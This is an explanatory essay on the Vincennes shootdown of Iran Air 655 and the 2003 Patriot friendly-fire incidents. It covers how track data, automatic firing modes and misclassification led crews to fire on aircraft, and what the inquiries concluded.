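Nobody can test this, because the ship did not record the internal circuit. The coordinator testified that he had reported a falling altitude, and he believed it, so he was probably not calling out ranges that his listeners misunderstood. He could still have confused range with altitude at his console. That would also fit scenario fulfilment, since a man who expected an attack would have had less reason to recheck a number that seemed to show one.

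### Track number 4474

Captain Rogers came to favour a different account, which would mean that the descent came from misattributed data. He spoke to students at the school in 1990 and gave Dotterway this account in interviews in 1991 and 1992.

Vincennes's computer first numbered the airliner 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number USS Sides was using, without alerting the operators. Each ship on the data link had its own block of numbers to assign, and Sides had taken 4131 from the wrong block.

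According to Rogers, the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign track number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. The British destroyer HMS Manchester joined Vincennes's data link and brought that track with it. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the four digits instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and got data for the A-6. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

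In a 2001 journal article, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma used the shootdown as a case study in poor data quality. By 2018, Cox was telling the 4474 story as fact in the US Navy's own history, giving the speed as 450 knots. He wrote that the report was true, "but for the wrong aircraft".

Part of the story is certainly right, and the fuller text of the U.S. Department of Defense report supports it better than the 1988 public version. The tapes show that Manchester joined the link at 06:51 and used the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. In the next minute, someone at a fire-control console aboard Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The public version included the selection but redacted Manchester's message. Dotterway worked from that version, so she had only Rogers's account of how the number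 came back into use.

The evidence for the rest is much weaker. Rogers's question and the answer come from his later interviews and do not appear in Fogarty's text. Crowe wrote that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, but Rogers said he heard the false answer at 20 miles. Rogers also held his fire at 20 miles, which would be odd if he had just heard that the aircraft was diving at him at 459 knots.

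The timing does not fit the coordinator's reports either. The number 4474 disappeared from Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it. Even if he looked at the very end of 06:52, the number was gone by about 06:53:45, when the coordinator was still giving the right altitude. The time line also does not show the coordinator selecting the A-6, and he remembered the airliner's number changing to 4131 while the plane was still more than 30 miles away.

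Dotterway tried to settle the matter statistically. She removed the recalled altitudes that roughly matched the tapes, along with two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine fell over time with a correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight downward line. Adding the A-6's figures brought the correlation to −0.90. She concluded that eight crew members had probably been looking at data from the A-6.

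This method was almost certain to find a second aircraft, because removing the memories that agree with a climb tends to leave a descent. The result also depends heavily on one man's memory of 12,000 feet. Without it, the other eight figures in her table have a correlation of only about −0.46. One of the two entries she removed as out of place was the coordinator's memory of 10,000 feet at 10 miles, so the final set includes nothing from the man who reported the descent.

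Her best evidence is about speed. Two crew members recalled 445 and 450 knots, far above anything the airliner reached and close to the A-6's 448. But both also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. To match that, the A-6 would have had to lose 4,100 feet in the 40 seconds before its number disappeared, and someone aboard Vincennes would have had to be watching it then. The airliner's wreckage did pass through 7,800 feet, though the time line gives no speed for it.

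Fogarty thought he had ruled out a mix-up on the data link, but he had established only that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. Rogers claimed that someone had asked about the old number, 4474, after it had moved to another aircraft. That could have happened, and it may have added to the belief in a fast, descending fighter. But a misread display more likely explains what the coordinator shouted between 15 miles and the launch. Rogers himself said the track number was only part of the explanation.

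### Equipment and training for the open ocean

In each of these explanations, a person makes a mistake that the equipment made easy, so critics of the ship's displays could accept any of the explanations and still put most of the blame on design.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and worked as designed. But he wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Cox records that the head of the Navy, Admiral Carlisle Trost, had objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf. Crowe defended the decision, arguing that Iran could launch Silkworm anti-ship missiles from the shore within minutes and that no other American ship was as capable of stopping them. He accepted that a long-range radar loses most of its advantage close to an enemy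 airfield.

The recommended changes show where the investigators saw weaknesses. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. He also wanted a way to make the IFF unit's range gate follow the aircraft an operator had selected, which would have guarded against the false Mode 2 reading. Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci saw a mock-up of the system on Wallops Island, Virginia. Afterward, Crowe thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested that the screens show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending".

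The crew's training had a similar gap. In an exercise near the Philippines on 9 May, Vincennes had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation found that the crew did this mainly with the encrypted Mode 4. This did little to prepare them for the Strait of Hormuz, where neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would answer in Mode 4. The ship had also left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two of the exercises that normally came first.

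The design critique is strongest on the military code, because neither the operator nor anyone listening to him could easily see that the reply came from the airfield. It is weaker on the reported descent, because Golf Whiskey could have checked that on his own read-out. Crist was severe about this, and wrote that the reports must have sounded "increasingly hysterical".

Fogarty recommended that nobody face disciplinary action. Cox writes that the whole chain of command backed him, but Crist marked that recommendation "disapproved" in his endorsement and referred to reasons that remain censored. The Navy punished no one, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit.

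### Whether the errors mattered

Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been the deciding factor in the shootdown, but Crowe doubted it. Crowe instead cited the gunfight, the aircraft's direct approach from a military airfield, the lack of identifying radar signals, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. He wrote that Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came".

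He discounted each sign that the aircraft was civilian. He reasoned that an attacker could send a civil code as camouflage. The aircraft was in an air corridor, but corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, and he thought an attacker would probably prefer to be in one. It was also climbing, but he argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still come down and attack. Fogarty reasoned similarly that any aircraft might be on a suicide mission.

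The worry had some basis. Besides the Iranian military flights along commercial routes, Iraqi aircraft had used air routes on their way to attack ships. The investigation's file also includes a 24 July message from the US defence attaché's office in Muscat with the subject line "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks".

But if an attacker can imitate whatever an airliner does correctly, an airliner has almost no way to prove that it is an airliner. Crowe's argument shows that none of these signs is conclusive, though they can still be useful evidence. How much a sign should change a captain's mind depends on how often airliners show it compared with attackers. If every airliner sends a civil code and half of all attackers send one as a disguise, the code doubles the odds that the aircraft is innocent. The code is useless only if attackers send it as reliably as airliners do.

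The sound part of Crowe's case is that the possibility of disguise limits what several signs can prove together. An attacker imitating an airliner will probably copy the code, the route and the climb. If one attacker in ten copies all three, those signs combined can multiply the odds of innocence by at most ten. That limit depends on how often attackers disguise themselves this way, which Crowe did not estimate. His example of Iranian aircraft concealing themselves was the silent F-4s of 18 April, which had not imitated other aircraft.

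The crew and their superiors also applied the idea of disguise selectively. An attacker posing as an airliner would not answer in Mode 2 with the code that the Americans associated with F-14s, so the possibility of disguise should have made that reply weaker evidence of an attack. Rogers instead gave the reply as a reason to fire, while the civil code did not count in the aircraft's favour.

Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators of "no hostile intent". He thought a crew would probably not regard an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, and he recommended that airliners climb to that height over land before crossing the Gulf. Flight 655 had clearance to only 14,000 feet. At that altitude, the best information available was whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and the false report reversed it.

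Crowe's remaining argument is that a captain who waits for better evidence may lose his ship, as the captain of USS Stark nearly did in 1987 when 37 of his crew died. That risk can justify firing before an attack is certain, but the evidence still matters, especially when hundreds of lives are at risk on both sides. If Crowe was also right that a captain would have fired even with a correct altitude and no military code, then any flight from Bandar Abbas that passed over a gunfight without answering the radio was in danger, and that danger came as much from the rules and the location as from the crew's mistakes.

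Crist drew part of that conclusion. He ordered a correction to the standing instruction that made crews mark every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty asked the Navy to train crews against disguise, using target drones that would fly like airliners close to simulated attackers.

### A captain in Iranian waters

Other critics thought the important decision was Rogers's choice to seek a fight, made before the airliner took off. In their view, that was why the crew expected an attack and had so little time.

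Cox gives much of the evidence. Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because Rogers handled it so aggressively, and he had repeatedly pressed Less for a more active role. On the morning of 3 July he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, until the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move. The ship's helicopter stayed to watch Iranian speedboats that were inside their own territorial waters. One boat fired ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, which Cox thinks was probably a warning. Rogers turned back at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Less did not know this when he gave permission to fire on the boats, which were not attacking any merchant ship at the time.

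David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, publicly made the charge of aggressiveness in 1989, and the retired Marine officer David Evans developed it in the Naval Institute's magazine in 1993. In July 1992, *Newsweek* published an investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles that accused the Navy of covering up where the ship had been. Crowe denied a cover-up. But he had told reporters in 1988 that Vincennes was in international waters, and he later admitted publicly that this was wrong. The full U.S. Department of Defense report records the ship's entry into Iranian waters, but that passage is blank in the public version.

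Rogers could defend his actions under the rules, which allowed a ship that had come under attack to pursue the attacker into territorial waters for as long as the threat remained imminent. He told the investigators that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him, and that fast boats attacking together could do serious damage to a cruiser's crew and equipment. Before giving permission, Less asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and Vincennes replied that they were closing. Fogarty accepted that Rogers had applied the rules correctly, but that depends on whether a short burst of fire near a helicopter counted as an attack, and whether any threat remained once the helicopter had flown clear.

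This critique explains much about the crew's state of mind, because the gunfight shaped what they expected. Cox notes that film from a camera team on board shows cheering, shouting and considerable confusion. But the critique does not explain why the coordinator reported a descent, and the captain held his fire at 20 miles, which counts against the idea that he was simply eager to shoot. An aggressive captain could put his crew in a position where a false report was likely to be fatal without causing the false report himself.

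### Iran's case and the settlement

According to Cox, Iranians still believe that the Americans shot the airliner down deliberately. They have serious grounds for suspicion. The most advanced air defence ship in the world had the correct altitude and code in its computer, and a smaller ship nearby judged the aircraft harmless. The first American account was wrong about every important detail of the aircraft and about the ship's position, and the captain received a medal.

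The records from the day suggest that the crew believed it was firing at a fighter. Vincennes's operators called the aircraft an Iranian fighter, and then an F-14, on an open distress frequency, before anyone had a reason to prepare an excuse. One operator repeatedly pressed the wrong button while trying to assign a missile. The ship then told its own headquarters that it had destroyed an F-14. A crew that knew it was aiming at an airliner would have had to stage all of this in a few minutes. Unfounded theories spread on the American side too. Cox recounts rumours that the airliner had been hiding a fighter at its wing, or that Iran had filled it with people who were already dead.

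The two governments also disagreed about who was responsible if the shootdown was an accident. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, because its boats had started the fighting and it had allowed an airliner to fly into the area. The public version of the U.S. Department of Defense report describes hostilities "ongoing for several hours" before the flight. Iranian boats had been challenging merchant ships since early that morning, but the American ships did not open fire until four minutes before the airliner took off.

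The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization found that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a hostile military aircraft and that the warships had no arrangements for coordinating with civil air traffic controllers. In March 1989 its governing council deplored the shootdown and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft, but did not condemn the United States.

Iran considered this inadequate and took the case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. It argued that the United States had broken the Chicago Convention, which governs international civil aviation, and the Montreal Convention, which covers unlawful acts against civil aircraft. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on jurisdiction. Without admitting legal liability, the United States expressed deep regret and agreed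 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died. The court closed the case without deciding whether a captain's honest belief in a false report could make the shot lawful.

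## March and April 2003: Patriot batteries fire on allied aircraft

Aboard Vincennes, the computer recorded the airliner's height and code correctly, but the captain was told something different. In 2003, the Patriot computers themselves made the error, labelling friendly jets as missiles before anyone looked at the screen. The crews had between a few seconds and a minute to discover the mistake.

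The Patriot crews had good reason to expect missiles. Iraq was firing short-range ballistic missiles, and Burnham's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* quotes the coalition's air commander, Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, on the "very real threat" of chemical or biological weapons. But coalition aircraft were also flying 2,000 sorties a day through the same airspace.

### From flight path to missile symbol

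Patriot's computer identifies an object largely by how it moves. It calculates the object's altitude, speed and trajectory from radar returns, then uses these measurements to distinguish aircraft from missiles and one kind of missile from another. It also predicts where a missile will land, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The computer displays the result as an icon on a digital map.

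The tactical control officer and an assistant sit side by side at the screens in the engagement control station. The assistant uses a joystick to "hook" a target and begin identifying it. Riggs (2004), who was embedded with a Patriot battalion as a Dallas television reporter, describes this arrangement in *Blue On Blue*. A vice president of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that in a busy fight both soldiers have the same display and confirm targets together.

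The icon does not show the object's speed. An operator has to press a tab called "track amplification data" to see whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. According to the Ministry of Defence, one of these was the lack of an IFF reply. That made some sense, since missiles do not send IFF replies. But if the operators saw a missile symbol, queried the track and got no answer, they might think they had two separate pieces of evidence, although the lack of a reply had already helped to produce the symbol.

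### What automatic mode left for people to do

Patriot crews could work in semi-automatic mode, where they approved each shot, or in automatic mode, where the system fired unless they stopped it. In both modes, they could abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that automatic firing suited Safeguard's task but not Patriot's, because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

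When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to defend against Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step of an interception. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode and kept relying on it. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence what the computer was doing.

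Investigators also described some batteries as "autonomous", meaning that they were working without their normal connection to battalion headquarters, whether or not they were in automatic mode. The battery that shot down the Tornado was autonomous, but the Ministry of Defence's account does not give its firing mode. The ministry describes a crew that had to decide whether to engage and then launched a missile, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. It is therefore unclear whether the crew had to approve the launch or the system would have fired unless they stopped it.

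### Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, flown by Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the two men ran their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot had just begun his descent when the missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet at 02:48 local time on 23 March.

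The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Flight International (2004) reported that the battery had successfully engaged one the previous day and that its operators were now monitoring up to 50 tracks. As the Tornado started down towards the airfield, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming directly at the battery.

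The track did not answer an IFF query, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence because an anti-radiation missile would be homing in on the battery's radar.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The false label came from one part of an ordinary descent. But the Ministry of Defence does not say how long reclassification would have taken, so it may not have happened within the minute the crew had. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

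The Tornado's speed should have been another clue that it was not a missile. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004) that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM. He put its speed at about 2,000 feet per second and the Tornado's at about 800. At those speeds, a HARM would cover the 25-kilometre engagement range given by Flight International in about 40 seconds, and the Tornado in about 100.

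Postol asked how the computer could have classified a subsonic aircraft as a supersonic missile. The board found that the criteria were very broad, which partly answers his question. But the ministry did not publish the speeds the criteria allowed or say whether anyone in the battery looked at the aircraft's speed before firing.

### The board's eight contributory factors

The board worked in parallel with the US Army's investigators. It had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It listed eight contributory factors.

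The first was Patriot's **classification criteria**, which its programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told Flight International that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria", which suggests that the Tornado was not unusual in meeting them.

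The board also found that the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Patriot crew had followed these rules, which required no further evidence once the false symbol appeared and the IFF query went unanswered.

Firing doctrine and training made further checks less likely. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and gave too little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to recognising false alarms. Flight International called the operators "newly trained" and the board called them fully trained, which could both be true. The board criticised what the Army had taught them.

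The battery was operating autonomously, which left its crew with a poor view of the wider airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links to it. The board thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013), points out that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to identify aircraft.

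The battery's **IFF procedures** were another factor. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board suspected that the poor link to headquarters had made the codes harder to get, and it concluded that not having them made the accident more likely. However, the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either if its whole IFF set had lost power.

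The **Tornado's own IFF** was the sixth factor. The board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault, but it had not reported the aircraft at all. The board concluded that a power supply failure was the most likely cause, because some such failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit.

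So the Tornado's crew were probably relying on false evidence too. Their switches were in the right positions and they had no warning of a fault, so they had good reason to believe they were identifying themselves. Riggs writes that another Patriot battery first heard that the dead airmen were to blame, and press reports said they had failed to turn the IFF on. The board rejected this, concluding that the navigator had not switched it off, either deliberately or by accident.

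The board next considered aircraft routing and airspace control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had reported that the Tornado missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. But the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or what their missiles could reach. If they had, the aircraft might have taken a different route. The crew could use the procedure for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed.

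Finally, the board found that the **instructions to aircrew** about flying without IFF were misleading. The ministry does not explain how.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but five of the board's eight factors concern the Patriot system, its rules or its operation. With so many aircraft in the air, some transponders were bound to fail, and this battery had no reliable second way to identify friendly aircraft.

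### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

The next incident took place on Monday 24 March. Central Command said in a statement that Tuesday, carried in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, that it had happened the day before. A US defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) also said Monday. Some accounts give the date as 25 March, including Flight International's, but that was written a year later.

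About 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, the kind of weapon Postol thought the crew that shot down the Tornado should have had in mind. It damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. Riggs was there and saw everything turn white. He told CBS that everyone thought the Iraqis were attacking with mortars.

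Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a surface-to-air missile radar was tracking him but may not have known it was a Patriot. If so, the warning was correct that a missile radar had locked on to his aircraft, but he was mistaken about whose radar it was. That error is closer to misattributed data than to a misclassified track. Coyle thought the pilot "did the right thing" by firing.

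The Air Force also insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Another F-16 pilot quoted there said that Patriots had been locking on to his colleagues "on a regular basis" and that there was now one fewer radar to target them. His remark shows that pilots had reason to fear Patriots as well as Iraqi missiles, though it does not show what the pilot who fired was thinking.

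The Patriot system had wrongly classified the F-16 as an enemy. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, which would have left nobody at the consoles to question the classification. The Los Angeles Times described the lock-on as preparation for firing a missile. The battery did not fire, and it is unclear how close it came.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Central Command completed its investigation of this incident along with the other two.

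### 2 April: Lieutenant White's F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave people back some control, but if the system was in automatic mode, readying a launcher could also fire it.

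Patriot crews already had reason to distrust their screens. In February, Riggs was in a battalion command post in Kuwait as soldiers watched what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. A Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. False missile tracks kept appearing over the following weeks, and the battalion described them in its daily reports.

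Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. He had recently written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". The jets were near Karbala, where intelligence officers had predicted that Iraq would fire missiles with chemical warheads at the troops advancing on Baghdad.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. One Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told its battalion headquarters, the Information Coordination Central, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected the jet. Its crew concluded that it was a missile heading for them and the unit they were protecting.

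Riggs had left this second battery, Echo Battery, before the shootdown, but unnamed sources described to him what its screens had shown. They said the track had the symbol for a ballistic missile, which also indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The sources said the track looked nothing like the false tracks the crew had seen before. If so, the crew's experience with false tracks may have made them more confident that this one was real.

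Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But the reports were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because the batteries used the same kind of radar, so whatever misled one could mislead another, and the headquarters had started from the first battery's report. Aboard Vincennes, the F-14 identification had gained support in a similar way, from people who believed that the signals intelligence room had already reported an F-14.

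### Who authorised the shot

Central Command says that battalion headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says that the tactical director there meant only to prepare the launchers when he gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot that his order would cause a launch.

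Riggs's sources support Hawley's account that an order to bring Echo's launchers up set off an automatic launch, but they do not say what the officer intended. If Hawley is right, the people involved believed the false track and acted on it, but nobody had yet decided to fire. That would make the shootdown weaker evidence of how readily people fire on a false warning, but stronger evidence that an automated system may need very little human action to fire.

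The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The batteries that held fire

Echo's crew could have checked the track's speed, but they fired before anyone did. Riggs's sources say that officers in Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, did make such a check that night. White's companion was still flying when the aircraft changed on Alpha's screen from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

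This suggests a crew could catch the error if it had time. Alpha had more time because it was farther from the front, while Echo's crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Because the battery had lost contact with headquarters, it had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If their account is accurate, one fatal mistake was enough to change how the unit responded to this kind of warning.

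### What remains secret or disputed

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had detailed computer tapes, but the public evidence for 2003 is much thinner. Riggs reported that none of the data recorders in Echo's battalion were working. Postol inferred from the British findings that the battery that shot down the Tornado had no working recorder either, though the Ministry of Defence does not say so. If he is right, the account of what that crew saw comes largely from what they told investigators.

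The ministry published only a six-page summary of the RAF inquiry. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and the summary it gave the press did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a faster missile. MIT Technology Review reported that the Army and Central Command would not comment beyond their official reports and that Raytheon declined interviews.

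The Ministry of Defence says the computers showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but Riggs's Army sources said they showed it as a cruise missile. The ministry's version is more reliable because the British board had the American witnesses' statements. Flight International says the missile that hit the Tornado was a PAC-3, the newer type, which destroys its target by striking it, but MIT Technology Review says it was the older PAC-2.

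The most important disagreement concerns White's aircraft. Central Command says that the batteries detected his jet and misidentified it. Hawley says that radar interference caused them to track a missile that did not exist. In his account, the PAC-3 interceptor searched for the false target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

If the track was White's jet, a better check of its speed should have shown Echo's crew that it was not a missile. But if the track was a phantom, the computer might have given it a missile's speed as well, and the crew would have needed evidence from outside the Patriot system. Alpha's experience suggests that the flight data could expose a false track, but that account concerns the other jet and comes only from unnamed sources.

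| Incident | What the machine showed | What was true | Possible checks | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 23 March (local time) | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, with no IFF reply | A British jet was descending to land, probably with a failed IFF power supply | Speed; headquarters' air picture; waiting to see if the label changed | About one minute |
| F-16, 24 March | To the pilot, probably a warning of a missile radar tracking him | The radar belonged to a US Patriot battery | Known positions of friendly batteries; a call to air controllers | Unknown |
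| F/A-18, 2 April | A ballistic missile heading for Echo Battery | Two US Navy jets were returning to their carrier; there was no missile | Speed; evidence from outside the Patriot system | Seconds |

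## 2003 to 2024: what the Patriot inquiries blamed and what was changed

The Army began drawing lessons while it was still withholding details of the three incidents. In July 2003, Government Executive reported on a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre rated electronic identification of aircraft as having "low reliability". Identification had also been unreliable in earlier exercises, and in some of them radars sent so many queries that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. The centre urged commanders not to leave batteries working on their own and to rely more on procedures, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. It also noted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

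### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, examined Patriot's missile defence as well as the shootdowns. Its task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of a secret report. It considered the missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The task force often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns, but it identified three shortfalls.

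The first was Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, which had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and support for a lasting fix. It wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and to give returning aircraft safe corridors, which would protect crews who didn't know their transponder had failed.

The second was the lack of a shared air picture. The task force found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not have the links and software to routinely exchange data and agree on what each track was, although people tended to assume they did this. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection, and in Iraq even that connection was sometimes weak.

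The third was the way the Army ran Patriot. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft.

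For this third shortfall, the task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. That remedy depends on fixing the other two shortfalls, because an operator with authority to overrule the computer but no reliable IFF or link to other units' radars has little to base a decision on except the track's own flight data.

### What a missile label was worth

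The task force's figures can be used to estimate how far a crew should have believed a missile symbol. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army review, reports that US batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the eleven engagements were fratricides. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives 25 per cent, or three in twelve, but this includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire.

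Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, a far lower rate than the figure of 18 per cent, which suggests a very inaccurate system. The rate per sighting was lower still. If each of the coalition's roughly 60 batteries had seen every flight once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million sightings, and two mistakes would be about one in 1.2 million. No battery saw every flight, so the true rate was higher, but the Defense Science Board also noted that with so many possible sightings, even a very rare failure could bring down a friendly aircraft.

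Both figures are correct because friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles by about 4,500 to one. The table varies the error rate while keeping the traffic and the nine missiles the same. It assumes that the computer recognises every real missile and that crews fire at everything it labels a missile.

| Error rate per friendly sortie | Friendly aircraft engaged in 41,000 sorties | Share of engagements aimed at a real missile |
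|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 result) | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 4,500 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |

Even if the computer misidentified only one friendly sortie in 1,000, crews would still fire at four or five friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

The number of missiles matters as much as the error rate. Iraq fired only nine at defended areas, but no Patriot crew knew in March 2003 that there would be so few. If Iraq had fired 900, crews who trusted the software would have been right 99.8 per cent of the time, even with two false labels, and training them to trust it would have looked sensible.

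The 82 per cent figure is probably too high, because it counts only the false labels that led to a shot. Patriot screens showed other false missiles, including the 15 that Riggs's sources said appeared on Echo Battery's screens the day after Lieutenant White's death. If all 15 were false, adding White's aircraft gives 16 false ballistic missile labels against nine real ones, and the label was right 36 per cent of the time. Counting the other false tracks that Riggs's battalion logged would lower that figure, though counting any Iraqi missiles that crews left alone because they threatened nothing would raise it.

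The computer's labeling of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile was even weaker evidence. None of the eleven engagements involved a real anti-radiation missile. If the physicist Theodore Postol was right that Iraq had none, the label could never correctly identify an Iraqi weapon, however accurate the computer was. In this case, the crews' superiors could have known the base rate of such missiles in advance.

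A quick check could have changed the odds considerably, because one independent piece of evidence can outweigh a label that is usually right. Suppose a missile label is right nine times for every two it is wrong, and the crew then finds that the track's speed is ten times more typical of an aircraft than of a missile. The odds that the track is a missile fall from 9:2 to 9:20, a probability of about 31 per cent. The factor of ten is invented for illustration.

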